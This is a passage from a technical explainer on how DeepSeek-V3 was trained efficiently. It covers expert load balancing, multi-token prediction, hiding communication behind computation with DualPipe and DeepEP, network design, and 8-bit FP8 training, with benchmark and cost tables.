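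This multi-token prediction adds arithmetic but gives the model more to learn from in the same text. If the module's layer has the same design as V3's other layers with experts, it uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token, which adds about 10 billion FLOP per token. That is roughly the difference between Nvidia's count per token and the lower count by Zhao and colleagues.

Users can discard the module after training or use it to speed up text generation by having it predict a second token, which the main model then checks. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 per cent of these predictions were correct and V3 produced 1.8 times as many tokens per second as a result.

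### Tests of both methods at larger scale

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes tests of both methods on a small model with 15.7 billion parameters (2.4 billion active) and a large one with 228.7 billion (20.9 billion active). For each test, DeepSeek trained two versions of a model on the same data, one with the method and one without. The small models trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large ones trained on 578 billion for the balancing test and 540 billion for the multi-token prediction test. DeepSeek removed the multi-token prediction module before evaluating the models, so running them took no extra computation.

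| Benchmark | Balancing by correction, small | Balancing by correction, large | Multi-token prediction, small | Multi-token prediction, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
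| MBPP (programming) | 36.6 → 35.8 | 59.2 → 61.2 | 35.8 → 36.8 | 61.6 → 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |

DeepSeek tested each method on ten benchmarks at two model sizes, and each method improved 17 of the 20 scores. Many of the gains are small. A gain of a point or two may be chance, because the two small models without the changes differ by 1.0 point on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, despite having the same size and amount of training text. The largest gain, 9.2 points on HumanEval, amounts to about 15 more solved problems out of 164. Multi-token prediction hardly changed how well the models predict ordinary text, so its benefit seems to lie in particular skills such as programming.

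Most of the new balancing method's advantage probably comes from evening out the experts' loads over a whole batch rather than within each text. This lets a text about programming, say, use some experts far more than others. Wang and colleagues had argued that the method works better because it has no penalty to interfere with learning. But the penalty in DeepSeek's comparison also demanded even loads within every text, so DeepSeek tried a penalty that applied to whole batches. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with the penalty on single texts, and 2.253 with either the batch penalty or the new method. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.085 and 2.080.

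V3 still used a very weak balance penalty (α = 0.0001) to prevent extreme imbalance within a text. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is therefore inaccurate to describe V3 as having no balance penalty. Li and colleagues found that balancing settings made little difference within a reasonable range, but in their runs DeepSeek's step of 0.001 could hurt models with 512 or more experts per layer. V3 has 256.

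Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert may take and let the excess skip the experts. Because its loads were even, V3 never had to do this in training. Li and colleagues found that processing every token gives a small but consistent improvement. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company kept the balancing method and the weak penalty in its next generation, and left multi-token prediction unchanged.

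### What latent attention saves

V3 also uses an unusual form of attention, multi-head latent attention, but it saves much more when the model is in use than in training. A model that generates text keeps data about every earlier token in memory to avoid recomputing them. V3 compresses these data to 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with the same number of heads (parallel units that each relate tokens in their own way) would need 32,768. Zhao and colleagues put the total over all layers at 70 kilobytes per token for V3, compared with 328 for Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

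In training, the model processes whole texts at once and doesn't build up this store. Compression still saves some memory for intermediate results, but it hardly changes the arithmetic outside the comparison of tokens. V3 has 187 million attention parameters per layer, compared with about 206 million for a conventional layer of the same width with 56 heads instead of V3's 128.

The compression adds arithmetic when the model is in use. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the preceding text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

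### What sparsity costs

Each token uses only 37 billion parameters, but the next token may need different ones, so the GPUs must hold all 671 billion. Zhang and Su assume 14 bytes per parameter in training: two for the parameter itself, four for its latest adjustment and eight for data that the training software keeps between steps. For V3 this comes to about 9,400 gigabytes, which would fill 118 H800s before they stored any intermediate results. A dense model with 37 billion parameters takes about the same arithmetic per token but needs only about 520 gigabytes, which fits in a single server with eight H800s. Sparsity therefore reduces the GPU-hours needed for a given level of performance but raises the minimum number of GPUs, though DeepSeek's cluster was well above that minimum.

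The model also needs a lot of memory when it is in use. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text at scale had 320 GPUs, which the company acknowledged could be too much for small teams. But Zhao and colleagues report that, for a single user, the complete model runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer GPU.

Mixture-of-experts also adds traffic between GPUs, because every layer with experts needs its own all-to-all exchange. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic over the slow links between servers but still left a lot of it.

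## How communication was hidden behind computation on slower links

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3's GPUs needed about as much time to exchange tokens with other servers as to process them. If each GPU had waited for every exchange to finish, it would have been idle for about half of the training run. DeepSeek reduced the data crossing the slow links between servers and scheduled the work so that a GPU could compute on one batch of text while another was in transit.

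### The layout on the cluster

DeepSeek divided V3's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages of about four layers each. Each stage ran on 128 of the 2,048 GPUs, split into two groups of 64. Each group filled eight servers and held all the routed experts for its layers, so a token never had to leave those servers to reach an expert. The two groups processed different text and combined their gradients at the end of each training step.

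DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it needs frequent exchanges over NVLink, which Nvidia had slowed. These exchanges are hard to hide behind computation, since the next calculation usually cannot start until the results arrive. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek still uses tensor parallelism selectively when serving the model, because it shortens the wait for each token.

Training without tensor parallelism meant that each GPU had to hold more of every layer. DeepSeek freed GPU memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass, and by keeping a running average of the parameters in CPU memory.

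### How much data had to move

Epoch AI's estimate of 11 days covered one of the four transfers in every layer with experts, which run out and back in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. For one transfer, with eight copies of each token at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the sum is:

8 copies × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ (2,048 GPUs × 50 GB/s) ≈ 11.1 days

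Epoch AI calculated 11 days and 7 hours, slightly more because it rounded the traffic up to 10²⁰ bytes. The table extends the calculation to all four transfers and then applies DeepSeek's two savings. First, DeepSeek sends each token to at most four servers, with one copy to each. Second, it uses 8-bit numbers when sending tokens to the experts, though the results come back at 16 bits.

| Transfer (days, calculated) | 8 copies, 16 bits | 4 copies, 16 bits | 4 copies, 8 bits on the way out |
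|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, out to the experts | 11.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Forward pass, back from the experts | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Backward pass, out to the experts | 11.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Backward pass, back from the experts | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 44.5 | 22.3 | 16.7 |

Without the savings, the transfers would take 45 days, close to the 54 days that pre-training took. The technical report's ratio of computation to communication, about one to one, fits 45 days better than 17, though real transfers are slower than ideal ones.

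All these figures assume that every link runs continuously at its full 50 GB/s and that every GPU sends and receives the same amount of data. At the 40 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues consider realistic, the 17 days become 21. The figures also leave out the traffic between pipeline stages and the exchange of parameter adjustments. However, they count every copy as InfiniBand traffic, although about one in eight goes to an expert in the token's own server if the experts receive equal numbers of tokens. Excluding those copies would reduce the 17 days to about 15.

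### Four servers per token

DeepSeek put 32 of each layer's 256 routed experts on each of the eight servers. For every token, the software adds up the two highest expert scores on each server and keeps the four servers with the highest sums. It then picks the token's eight experts from the 128 on those servers. This limit can exclude experts that would otherwise have been picked. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek tested how this routing affects accuracy, but they publish a figure only for 8-bit training.

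Limiting each token to four servers saves traffic because each server receives only one copy of a token over InfiniBand, even if it holds several of the token's experts. The copy goes to the GPU in the same position as the sender, which forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the experts. Forwarding would reduce InfiniBand traffic even without the limit. Eight experts chosen at random would be spread over 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so a token would need 5.3 copies instead of eight. The limit reduces this to at most four, a further saving of about a quarter.

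NVLink has to forward tokens within each server as fast as InfiniBand delivers them. Its practical speed of 160 GB/s is 3.2 times that of InfiniBand, so a token can use an average of 3.2 experts per server, or about 13 across four servers, before NVLink becomes the slower link. V3 uses eight experts per token. If they are spread across all four servers, the average is two per server, and NVLink needs less than two-thirds of the time that InfiniBand does.

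### The GPU's own part in communication

An H800 has 132 processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and V3's training reserved up to 20 of them for communication. The network cards could not forward data to NVLink themselves, so the reserved units did it. According to Zhao and colleagues, these units also prepared the network cards' send requests, converted number formats and added up the experts' results as they came back.

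DeepSeek's engineers divided the 20 units into ten channels. Separate groups of threads handled sending over InfiniBand, forwarding to NVLink and receiving from NVLink while tokens were going out, and the software moved threads between these jobs as the load changed. The engineers also wrote some instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level programming language, so that communication would use less of the cache it shared with the computing units.

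This left 112 units for the model's arithmetic. If computing speed is proportional to the number of units, a GPU with all 132 available would compute up to 18 per cent faster. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to add a separate processor for network traffic.

### DualPipe

Waiting for the remaining traffic would still have taken too long, so DeepSeek used DualPipe, a schedule that decides which batch each GPU works on and when. DualPipe divides the text of a training step into small batches and feeds them into the pipeline from both ends.

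The table below shows a simplified version with four GPUs. Batches A1 to A5 enter at GPU 1 and batches B1 to B5 at GPU 4. A batch name alone marks a forward pass, and a name with "back" marks a backward pass, which runs through the stages in reverse order. All time slots in the table have the same length, though in practice a backward pass takes longer.

| Slot | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
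| 1 | A1 | idle | idle | B1 |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B1 | B2 |
| 3 | A3 | B1 | A1 | B3 |
| 4 | B1 | A2 | B2 | A1 |
| 5 | A4 + B1 back | B2 | A2 | B4 + A1 back |
| 6 | B2 | A3 + B1 back | B3 + A1 back | A2 |
| 7 | A5 + B2 back | B3 + A1 back | A3 + B1 back | B5 + A2 back |

No GPU waits more than one slot for its first batch, whereas GPU 4 would wait three slots in an ordinary four-stage pipeline. But GPU 1 now runs the first stage for the A batches and the last stage for the B batches, so it has to hold the parameters of both. Every other GPU also holds two stages.

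From slot 5 onwards, GPUs begin to run a forward pass of one batch together with a backward pass of another. These pairs are where DualPipe hides the communication. Within a layer, a batch needs the GPU for attention, then the network to reach the experts, then the GPUs again for the experts' arithmetic, and the network once more for the way back. GPU 1 can interleave A4 and B1 so that one is on the network while the other is on the GPU:

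| Moment | The GPU computes | The network carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts, backward pass of B1 | A4's tokens to their experts |
| 2 | Experts, forward pass of A4 | B1's error signals back from the experts |
| 3 | Attention, backward pass of B1 | A4's results back from the experts |
| 4 | Attention of the next layer, forward pass of A4 | B1's error signals to the experts of the layer before |

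The cycle then repeats, with A4 one layer further on and B1 one layer further back. The method works best when communication takes no longer than the computation running at the same time. DeepSeek's engineers tuned how many processing units communication and computation each got.

A forward pass is paired with a backward pass because the backward pass has more computation to hide transfers behind. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's engineers also considered pairing two forward passes, but found less opportunity to hide transfers because a forward pass has only about half as much computation as a backward pass.

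### Idle time and memory compared with older schedules

The technical report compares DualPipe with two earlier schedules. In 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), each GPU alternates between forward and backward passes once the pipeline is full. ZB1P, from a family of schedules designed for zero idle time, splits the backward pass in two. The GPU first calculates the error signals that the previous stage needs, then calculates the adjustments to its own stage's parameters later, when it would otherwise be idle.

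In the formulas below, P is the number of GPUs in the pipeline. F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B is the time for a full backward pass, and W is the part of B spent computing gradients for the weights. F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap.

Suppose a pipeline has 16 stages, a forward pass takes one unit of computation, and a backward pass takes two, one of them for the weight gradients. Each pass also needs one unit of communication. Then F = 2, B = 3 and W = 1, and F&B = 3 if pairing the passes hides all the communication.

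| Schedule | Idle time per GPU in each step | Example, in units (calculated) | Copies of the parameters | Batches' worth of intermediate results in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (P − 1)(F + B) | 75 | 1 | 16 |
| ZB1P | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 45 | 1 | 16 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 21 | 2 | 17 |

Most of DualPipe's advantage over ZB1P comes from hiding communication. If communication took no time in the same example, ZB1P would be idle for 15 units and DualPipe for 14. With communication included, DualPipe has 24 fewer idle units than ZB1P, but hiding the communication itself can save more. Each of V3's pipelines received 120 sequences per step (15,360 ÷ 128). If a pipeline took them one at a time, hiding two units of communication for each would save up to 240 units, ten times the saving in idle time.

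DeepSeek considered the memory needed for the second copy of the parameters acceptable because the experts, which hold nearly all of them, were spread over 64 GPUs. Based on the figures in the previous section, one copy has about 1.7 billion parameters per GPU, 0.6 billion of them in routed experts. At six bytes each, two for the parameter and four for its latest adjustment, the second copy would take up roughly 10 of an H800's 80 gigabytes.

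This duplication turned out to be unnecessary. In *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the schedule consists of two mirrored halves. In the four-GPU example, GPUs 1 and 4 hold the same two stages and do the same kind of work at the same time. They kept one half and sent each batch through the GPUs and then back. To use the same number of GPUs, they cut the model into twice as many stages.

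Each GPU then holds one copy's worth of parameters, and idle time in the 16-GPU example rises only from 21 to 22.5 units. Traffic between stages doubles but is still small compared with the exchange with the experts. DeepSeek added this version to its published code as DualPipeV.

### Where the 19.9 seconds went

Zhao and colleagues break down the time of a V3 training step on 2,048 GPUs.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share (calculated) |
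|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes run in pairs | 13.95 | 70% |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 2.06 | 10% |
| Backward passes on their own, error signals | 1.99 | 10% |
| Forward passes on their own | 1.13 | 6% |
| Backward passes on their own, parameter adjustments | 0.48 | 2% |
| Updating the parameters | 0.29 | 1% |
| Whole step | 19.93 | 100% |

Over all of pre-training, the idle time adds up to about 275,000 GPU-hours, or $0.55 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. By the formula above, the idle time in each step does not depend on how many batches go through the pipeline, which helps explain why small training steps are inefficient. When pre-training began with 3,072 sequences per step, each pipeline had only 24 sequences to spread the idle time over.

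The breakdown does not show how completely DualPipe hid the transfers. GPUs may also have waited for data during the 13.95 seconds of paired work, and the timings would include that wait. If the estimated 17 to 21 days of transfers had been added to the computation time, each step would have taken six to eight seconds longer, and pre-training would have needed about 3.5 to 3.7 million GPU-hours instead of the reported 2.664 million.

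In that case communication would take up 24 to 28 per cent of the longer step. Nvidia's engineers report that with V3's experts spread over 64 GPUs, the exchange can still account for 30 to 40 per cent of the time per step. The idealised estimate is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what DeepSeek gained by hiding the transfers.

### Two networks, one speed

The step times come from a test in which Zhao and colleagues rewired the cluster to compare two networks. V3 had been trained on a multi-plane network, which consists of eight separate InfiniBand networks. The first GPU of every server connects to the first network, the second GPU to the second, and so on. Data going to a GPU on a different network has to switch networks inside a server. The other layout tested was a more conventional one that connects all the GPUs in a single network.

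Training ran at 272.80 billion tokens per day on the eight networks and 272.52 billion on the single one. The difference of 0.1 per cent is within normal fluctuation. The two setups also performed similarly in separate communication tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute that similarity to Nvidia's software, which moves data over NVLink inside a server where needed with either setup.

The eight networks are cheaper than a single network only in larger clusters. Two layers of DeepSeek's 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 GPUs, with 64 switches serving 32 GPUs each and another 32 joining those switches. A larger single network needs a third layer, while eight separate networks can connect up to 16,384 GPUs with two layers each.

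| Network | Maximum GPUs | Switches | Estimated cost | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, two layers | 2,048 | 96 | $9 million | $4,390 |
| Eight networks, two layers each | 16,384 | 768 | $72 million | $4,390 |
| One network, three layers | 65,536 | 5,120 | $491 million | $7,500 |

These are Zhao and colleagues' estimates, based on a published method for pricing networks, not what DeepSeek paid. At the three-layer price per GPU, connecting 16,384 GPUs would cost about $123 million, so the multi-plane design would save about $50 million. At the size of V3's cluster, the design saves nothing per GPU. DeepSeek had designed the network for a much larger cluster than it could get, and the speed test covers only the smaller size.

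With two layers, data also passes through fewer switches, which shortens delays. Congestion in one of the eight networks does not spread to the others.

### What the software could not replace

The H800 computes as fast as the H100 in the number formats that matter for language models, so DeepSeek's engineers had to make up only for its slower links. This limits what the case can show about working around export rules. If Nvidia had met the 2022 limit by cutting the chip's computing speed by 70 per cent instead of slowing its links, the same cluster would have needed about 180 days for V3's pre-training. Better scheduling could have recovered little of that time, since it only reduces how long chips wait. Developers would have had to use more chips, accept a longer run or find ways to train with less arithmetic.

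The H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth seems to have slowed V3's exchange of data between experts only slightly. InfiniBand was the bottleneck there, and an H100 server with the same network cards has the same bottleneck. Most of the work on hiding transfers therefore addressed a problem that developers with unrestricted chips also have, and many of them adopted DeepSeek's methods. The reduced NVLink bandwidth mattered more in deciding how to split the model across GPUs, because it made tensor parallelism less attractive.

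### Later use of the methods

DeepSeek published DualPipe in February 2025 and has also released its communication software, DeepEP. Much of the early reuse was in serving models. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, used DeepEP to help reproduce DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). vLLM, a rival program, has also integrated DeepEP.

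Using DeepEP for training could take more work. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes adding it to TorchTitan, an open training framework. Speed did not rise as expected when the company's engineers spread the experts over more GPUs. They traced the problem to DeepEP's code for traffic within a server and began adjusting the number of processing units that code used.

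That number has since fallen. According to the documentation of DeepSeek's *DeepEP*, the second version needs four to six units for training like V3's, where the first needed 24, and is at least as fast. With six, an H800 would have 126 units left for computing instead of the 112 it had in V3's training. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* reports that the company's own library comes close to the full speed of the network cards with about four units.

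DeepEP has also spread beyond Nvidia's chips. It has an experimental branch for AMD's GPUs, and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads has adapted the code to its own chips as *MT DeepEP*.

Nvidia's training software now pairs forward and backward passes in a similar way to DualPipe, on top of the older 1F1B schedule. *Piper* (2026) lets developers describe such schedules in a few lines instead of building each one by hand. Its developers used it to express DualPipe and other new schedules, and trained 6 to 30 per cent faster than with existing frameworks, including Nvidia's. DeepSeek extended DualPipe in *mHC* (2025), a paper on wider connections between a model's layers, which increase the traffic between pipeline stages.

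DeepSeek's V4 models use those connections, and their training still uses an adjusted version of DualPipe. But *DeepSeek-V4* drops the four-server limit, so a token can use experts on any server in its group. The company redesigned how it divides work among GPUs to keep training efficient without the limit.

V4 also hides transfers at a finer scale, within a single layer. The software divides the experts into small groups, called waves. The GPU starts computing on one wave's tokens as soon as they arrive, while the network brings in the next wave's tokens and carries away the previous wave's results. DeepSeek tested this method on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. In general use of the model, the method ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delay matters most. DeepSeek gives no such figure for pre-training.

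The V4 paper also calculates how fast a link must be to hide its transfers behind computation. For each expert that a token uses, the GPUs perform 6 × h × d FLOP, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the width of the expert. They move 3 × h bytes, one per number on the way out and two on the way back. That is 2 × d FLOP per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro, so a 1 GB/s link can hide its transfers behind about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of expert computation. V3's experts are narrower, at 2,048 numbers, so the same link could hide them behind only 4.1 trillion.

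Once a link is fast enough by this measure, more bandwidth brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for the balance point. It found that power becomes the limit instead, because the chips reach their maximum power draw and slow down when computing, memory and network all run at full load.

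## How 8-bit training was made to work, and the tests behind it

DeepSeek ran most of V3's arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format that has twice the peak speed of 16-bit BF16 and needs half the memory and network traffic. But FP8 rounds numbers coarsely, which can make a model worse or cause its training to fail. DeepSeek's engineers had to keep a few very large numbers from making the rounding of all the others less accurate, and to compensate for imprecise addition inside the chip.

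### What fits into 8 bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, several store the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the rest, called the mantissa, store its digits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defined two 8-bit versions, named for their numbers of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Values from 1 up to 2 |
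|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 448 | 0.00195 | 8 |
| E5M2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 4 |
| BF16 | about 10³⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 128 |

E4M3 can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of 0.125, so rounding can change a number by up to 6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in BF16.

E4M3 also covers a narrow range, so before converting an array of numbers (a tensor), the software divides them all by a scale chosen to make the largest 448, the format's maximum. After the multiplication, it multiplies the scale back in. The usual practice was to use one scale for the whole tensor, which works badly if the tensor contains an outlier, a number far larger than the rest.

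If the largest number in a tensor is 1,792, the scale is 1,792 ÷ 448 = 4, and the smallest step E4M3 can represent grows from 0.00195 to 0.0078. The table shows what happens to four ordinary numbers elsewhere in the tensor with this scale, and with a scale based on the largest of the four.

| Original number | After rounding, scale set by the outlier | After rounding, own scale (0.7 ÷ 448) |
|---|---|---|
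| 0.7 | 0.6875 | 0.7 |
| 0.045 | 0.0469 | 0.0438 |
| 0.012 | 0.0156 | 0.0117 |
| 0.0035 | 0 | 0.0035 |

With the outlier's scale, the third number is 30 per cent too high and the fourth becomes zero. With their own scale, all four stay within 3 per cent of their original values.

### One scale for every 128 numbers

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. For activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, a group is a strip of 128 numbers from one token. A token's list of 7,168 numbers therefore has 56 scales, and an outlier affects only the 127 other numbers in its strip. For parameters, each scale covers a 128 × 128 block.

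Small groups also made E5M2 unnecessary. Earlier systems used it for gradients, which vary more in size than activations do. Values within a group of 128 vary less, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 throughout and gain precision from its extra mantissa bit. DeepSeek also calculated each scale from the current values, whereas some earlier systems estimated it from the maximum in previous training steps.

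A strip's scale can be factored out of a sum only if the strip runs in the direction in which the chip adds. In the forward pass, the chip adds over the 7,168 numbers of one token. When it calculates the adjustments to the parameters, it adds over tokens, so the software has to convert the activations back from FP8, regroup them into strips of 128 tokens and round them again.

Square blocks would avoid the regrouping, since they have the same shape in both directions. DeepSeek tried them in the part of the backward pass that carries error signals from layer to layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says in an appendix that a model with about 16 billion parameters then diverged, meaning its training broke down, in a run of around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek hypothesizes that error signals are much larger for some tokens than for others. In a square block, one token with large error signals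 sets the scale for 127 others.

DeepSeek restricts the scales to powers of two for some of the activations it has to regroup. Changing such a scale alters a number's exponent but not its digits, so the second rounding adds no error unless the number falls outside the format's range.

### Adding up the products

Each number a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of thousands of products. The H800's Tensor Cores, which compute these sums, keep only about 14 significant bits when they add FP8 products. FP32, the 32-bit format normally used for such sums, keeps 24.

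The chip adds 32 products at a time and cuts off the bits that do not fit. With 14 bits, it can store only whole numbers when the total is between 8,192 and 16,384. If the running total is 10,000 and the next 32 products come to 100.9, the chip stores the new total as 10,100. When the products are all positive, these losses add up, so the error grows with the length of the sum. In a preliminary test, DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, and found errors of up to nearly 2 per cent.

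DeepSeek's remedy was to stop the Tensor Cores after every 128 products. The software copies the partial sum to the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, the CUDA Cores, and adds it to a running total in FP32. A sum of 4,096 products thus consists of 32 short ones. The groups of numbers that share a scale are also 128 long, so the software can apply the scales at the same moment:

result = Σ over groups (activation scale × parameter scale × sum of the group's 128 products)

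DeepSeek reports that 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without slowing the GPU much. While one set of threads copies and adds, another can keep the Tensor Cores busy. According to the technical report, this hides most of the overhead of applying the scales, but Zhao and colleagues later listed that overhead among the H800's limitations and called it large. In both papers, the researchers ask chip makers to build the scaling and the more precise addition into the Tensor Cores.

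### What stayed at higher precision

| Format | Where V3's training used it |
|---|---|
| FP8 | Multiplications by the parameters in the forward and backward passes; most activations stored for the backward pass; tokens on their way to the experts |
| A special 12-bit format | Stored results of attention |
| BF16 | Results coming back from the experts; two running averages that the software keeps for each parameter |
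| BF16 or FP32 | Routers; normalisation; the attention step that relates tokens to one another; the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back |
| FP32 | The master copy of the parameters; gradients as they add up over a batch |

An FP32 master copy matters because a single adjustment is often tiny compared with the parameter, so rounding would erase most adjustments if the only copy were in FP8. The routers need precision because a small error in a score can send a token to a different expert.

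Many parts stayed in higher precision, but they account for little of the arithmetic. If all the other multiplications by parameters used FP8, about 86 per cent of V3's FLOP would have been in FP8, by the operation counts given earlier.

### The tests against BF16

To test the whole method, DeepSeek trained mixture-of-experts models of two sizes in both FP8 and BF16. The smaller model had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had about 230 billion and trained on about 0.9 trillion. At both sizes, the prediction error in FP8 stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in BF16, which DeepSeek considers well within the random variation of training.

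That gap is small, but DeepSeek treated a gain of 0.2 to 0.25 per cent as an improvement when it compared balancing methods. The gap here is at most 0.25 per cent, and may typically be smaller. The published comparison includes error curves but no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether particular skills suffered.

V3 is nearly three times as large as the bigger test model and was trained on about 16 times as much text. Either difference could affect how well 8-bit training works. Size mattered when Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) compared E4M3 and E5M2 for gradients in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*. They found no real difference in a model with 843 million parameters, but E5M2 was clearly worse in one with 8 billion.

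FP8 training can also become unstable late in a run. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites a case in which Llama models with 7 billion parameters began to diverge after 200 billion tokens in FP8. The developers of the open model Apertus switched an 8-billion-parameter version to FP8, with one scale per tensor, after about 8 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training was stable for another 300 billion tokens before the error rose substantially, and that the team went back to an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek's tests were long enough to catch a failure that starts after 200 billion tokens, but not one that appears only after several trillion.

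DeepSeek reported no rollbacks or irrecoverable jumps in error while training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so FP8 did not make the training collapse. It is unknown whether V3 would have been slightly better in BF16, because nobody has trained the same model in BF16. Doing so would take at least as many GPU-hours as the original run.

Nvidia has since tested one of its own models, trained mostly in a 4-bit format, with a check that needs less compute. It copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the copies' error differed from the 4-bit run's by less than 0.4 per cent on average. The V3 report describes no such test. Training one copy of V3 for that many tokens would have taken about 13,000 GPU-hours at its reported speed, or 0.5 per cent of pre-training, and somewhat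 more in BF16. But the test measures only what a model gains by switching at that point, so it can't reveal damage from earlier training that a short period in BF16 doesn't repair.

### How much time FP8 saved

In theory, FP8 doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. The whole training step speeds up much less, because it also includes communication and attention. If the multiplications that move to FP8 take up half of a BF16 step, doubling their speed shortens the step by a quarter, so training processes 33 per cent more tokens per second. Converting numbers between formats offsets part of this gain.

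DeepSeek published no BF16 speed for V3, so the actual gain from FP8 is unknown. The reported training speed does not show the gain either, because it is 39 per cent of the BF16 peak and so physically possible without FP8. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's engineers put the gain for large mixture-of-experts models at roughly 10 to 25 per cent. On that basis, V3's pre-training would have needed 2.9 to 3.3 million GPU-hours in BF16 instead of 2.664 million, or 5 to 14 more days on the same cluster.

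A careless implementation can lose the whole gain. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed of a model with V3's design under BF16, Nvidia's version of block scaling, and the paper's own method, which uses fewer conversions. The tests ran on a cluster of 256 Nvidia GPUs from the H100's generation.

| GPUs sharing a layer's experts | BF16, tokens per second per GPU | FP8 with Nvidia's block scaling | FP8 with fewer conversions |
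|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,109 | 1,146 (+3%) | 1,176 (+6%) |
| 16 | 939 | 938 (0%) | 1,012 (+8%) |
| 32 | 671 | 644 (−4%) | 779 (+16%) |

The figures are a poor guide to DeepSeek's own speed, because V3's training overlapped communication with computation and none of these runs did. Nvidia's version also sent tokens to the experts in BF16. But Wang, Su and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's method involves up to 12 conversions in each forward and backward pass through a layer's experts, compared with two in theirs, so V3 probably gained less from FP8 than it could have.

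### Memory and network traffic

Nvidia's engineers estimate that FP8 saves about 16 gigabytes of activation memory per GPU for V3, a fifth of an H800's memory. This was useful because DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism. The saving depends on the implementation. In most of the settings Wang, Su and colleagues tried, Nvidia's block scaling used more memory than BF16, while in one of them their own method used 8 gigabytes less.

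DeepSeek saved further memory by keeping the two running averages for each parameter in BF16 instead of FP32, without a noticeable loss of quality. This saved four bytes per parameter, or about 2,700 gigabytes across all 671 billion parameters, as much as 34 H800s can hold.

Sending tokens to the experts in FP8 halved that part of the traffic. Conversion also takes time here, but it hardly matters at V3's dimensions. With 32 GPUs sharing the experts, Wang, Su and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds for a transfer in FP8, including conversions, and 7.3 milliseconds in BF16.

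The results the experts sent back stayed in BF16 because they need more precision. Zhao and colleagues tried to compress them with their own format, which stores logarithms. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, a 10-bit version came close to BF16. DeepSeek did not adopt it because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to the exchange.

### Was V3 the first?

The technical report's claim that DeepSeek validated FP8 training on an extremely large model "for the first time" is hard to defend if it covers all models, including closed ones. In November 2023, more than a year before V3, Inflection AI announced a closed model that it had trained in FP8 mixed precision on 5,000 H100s. The company put the training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP in *Inflection-2* (2023), 2.7 times the count for V3's pre-training. It did not describe its method or give the model's size,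 so V3 may still have been the largest model trained in FP8 by number of parameters.

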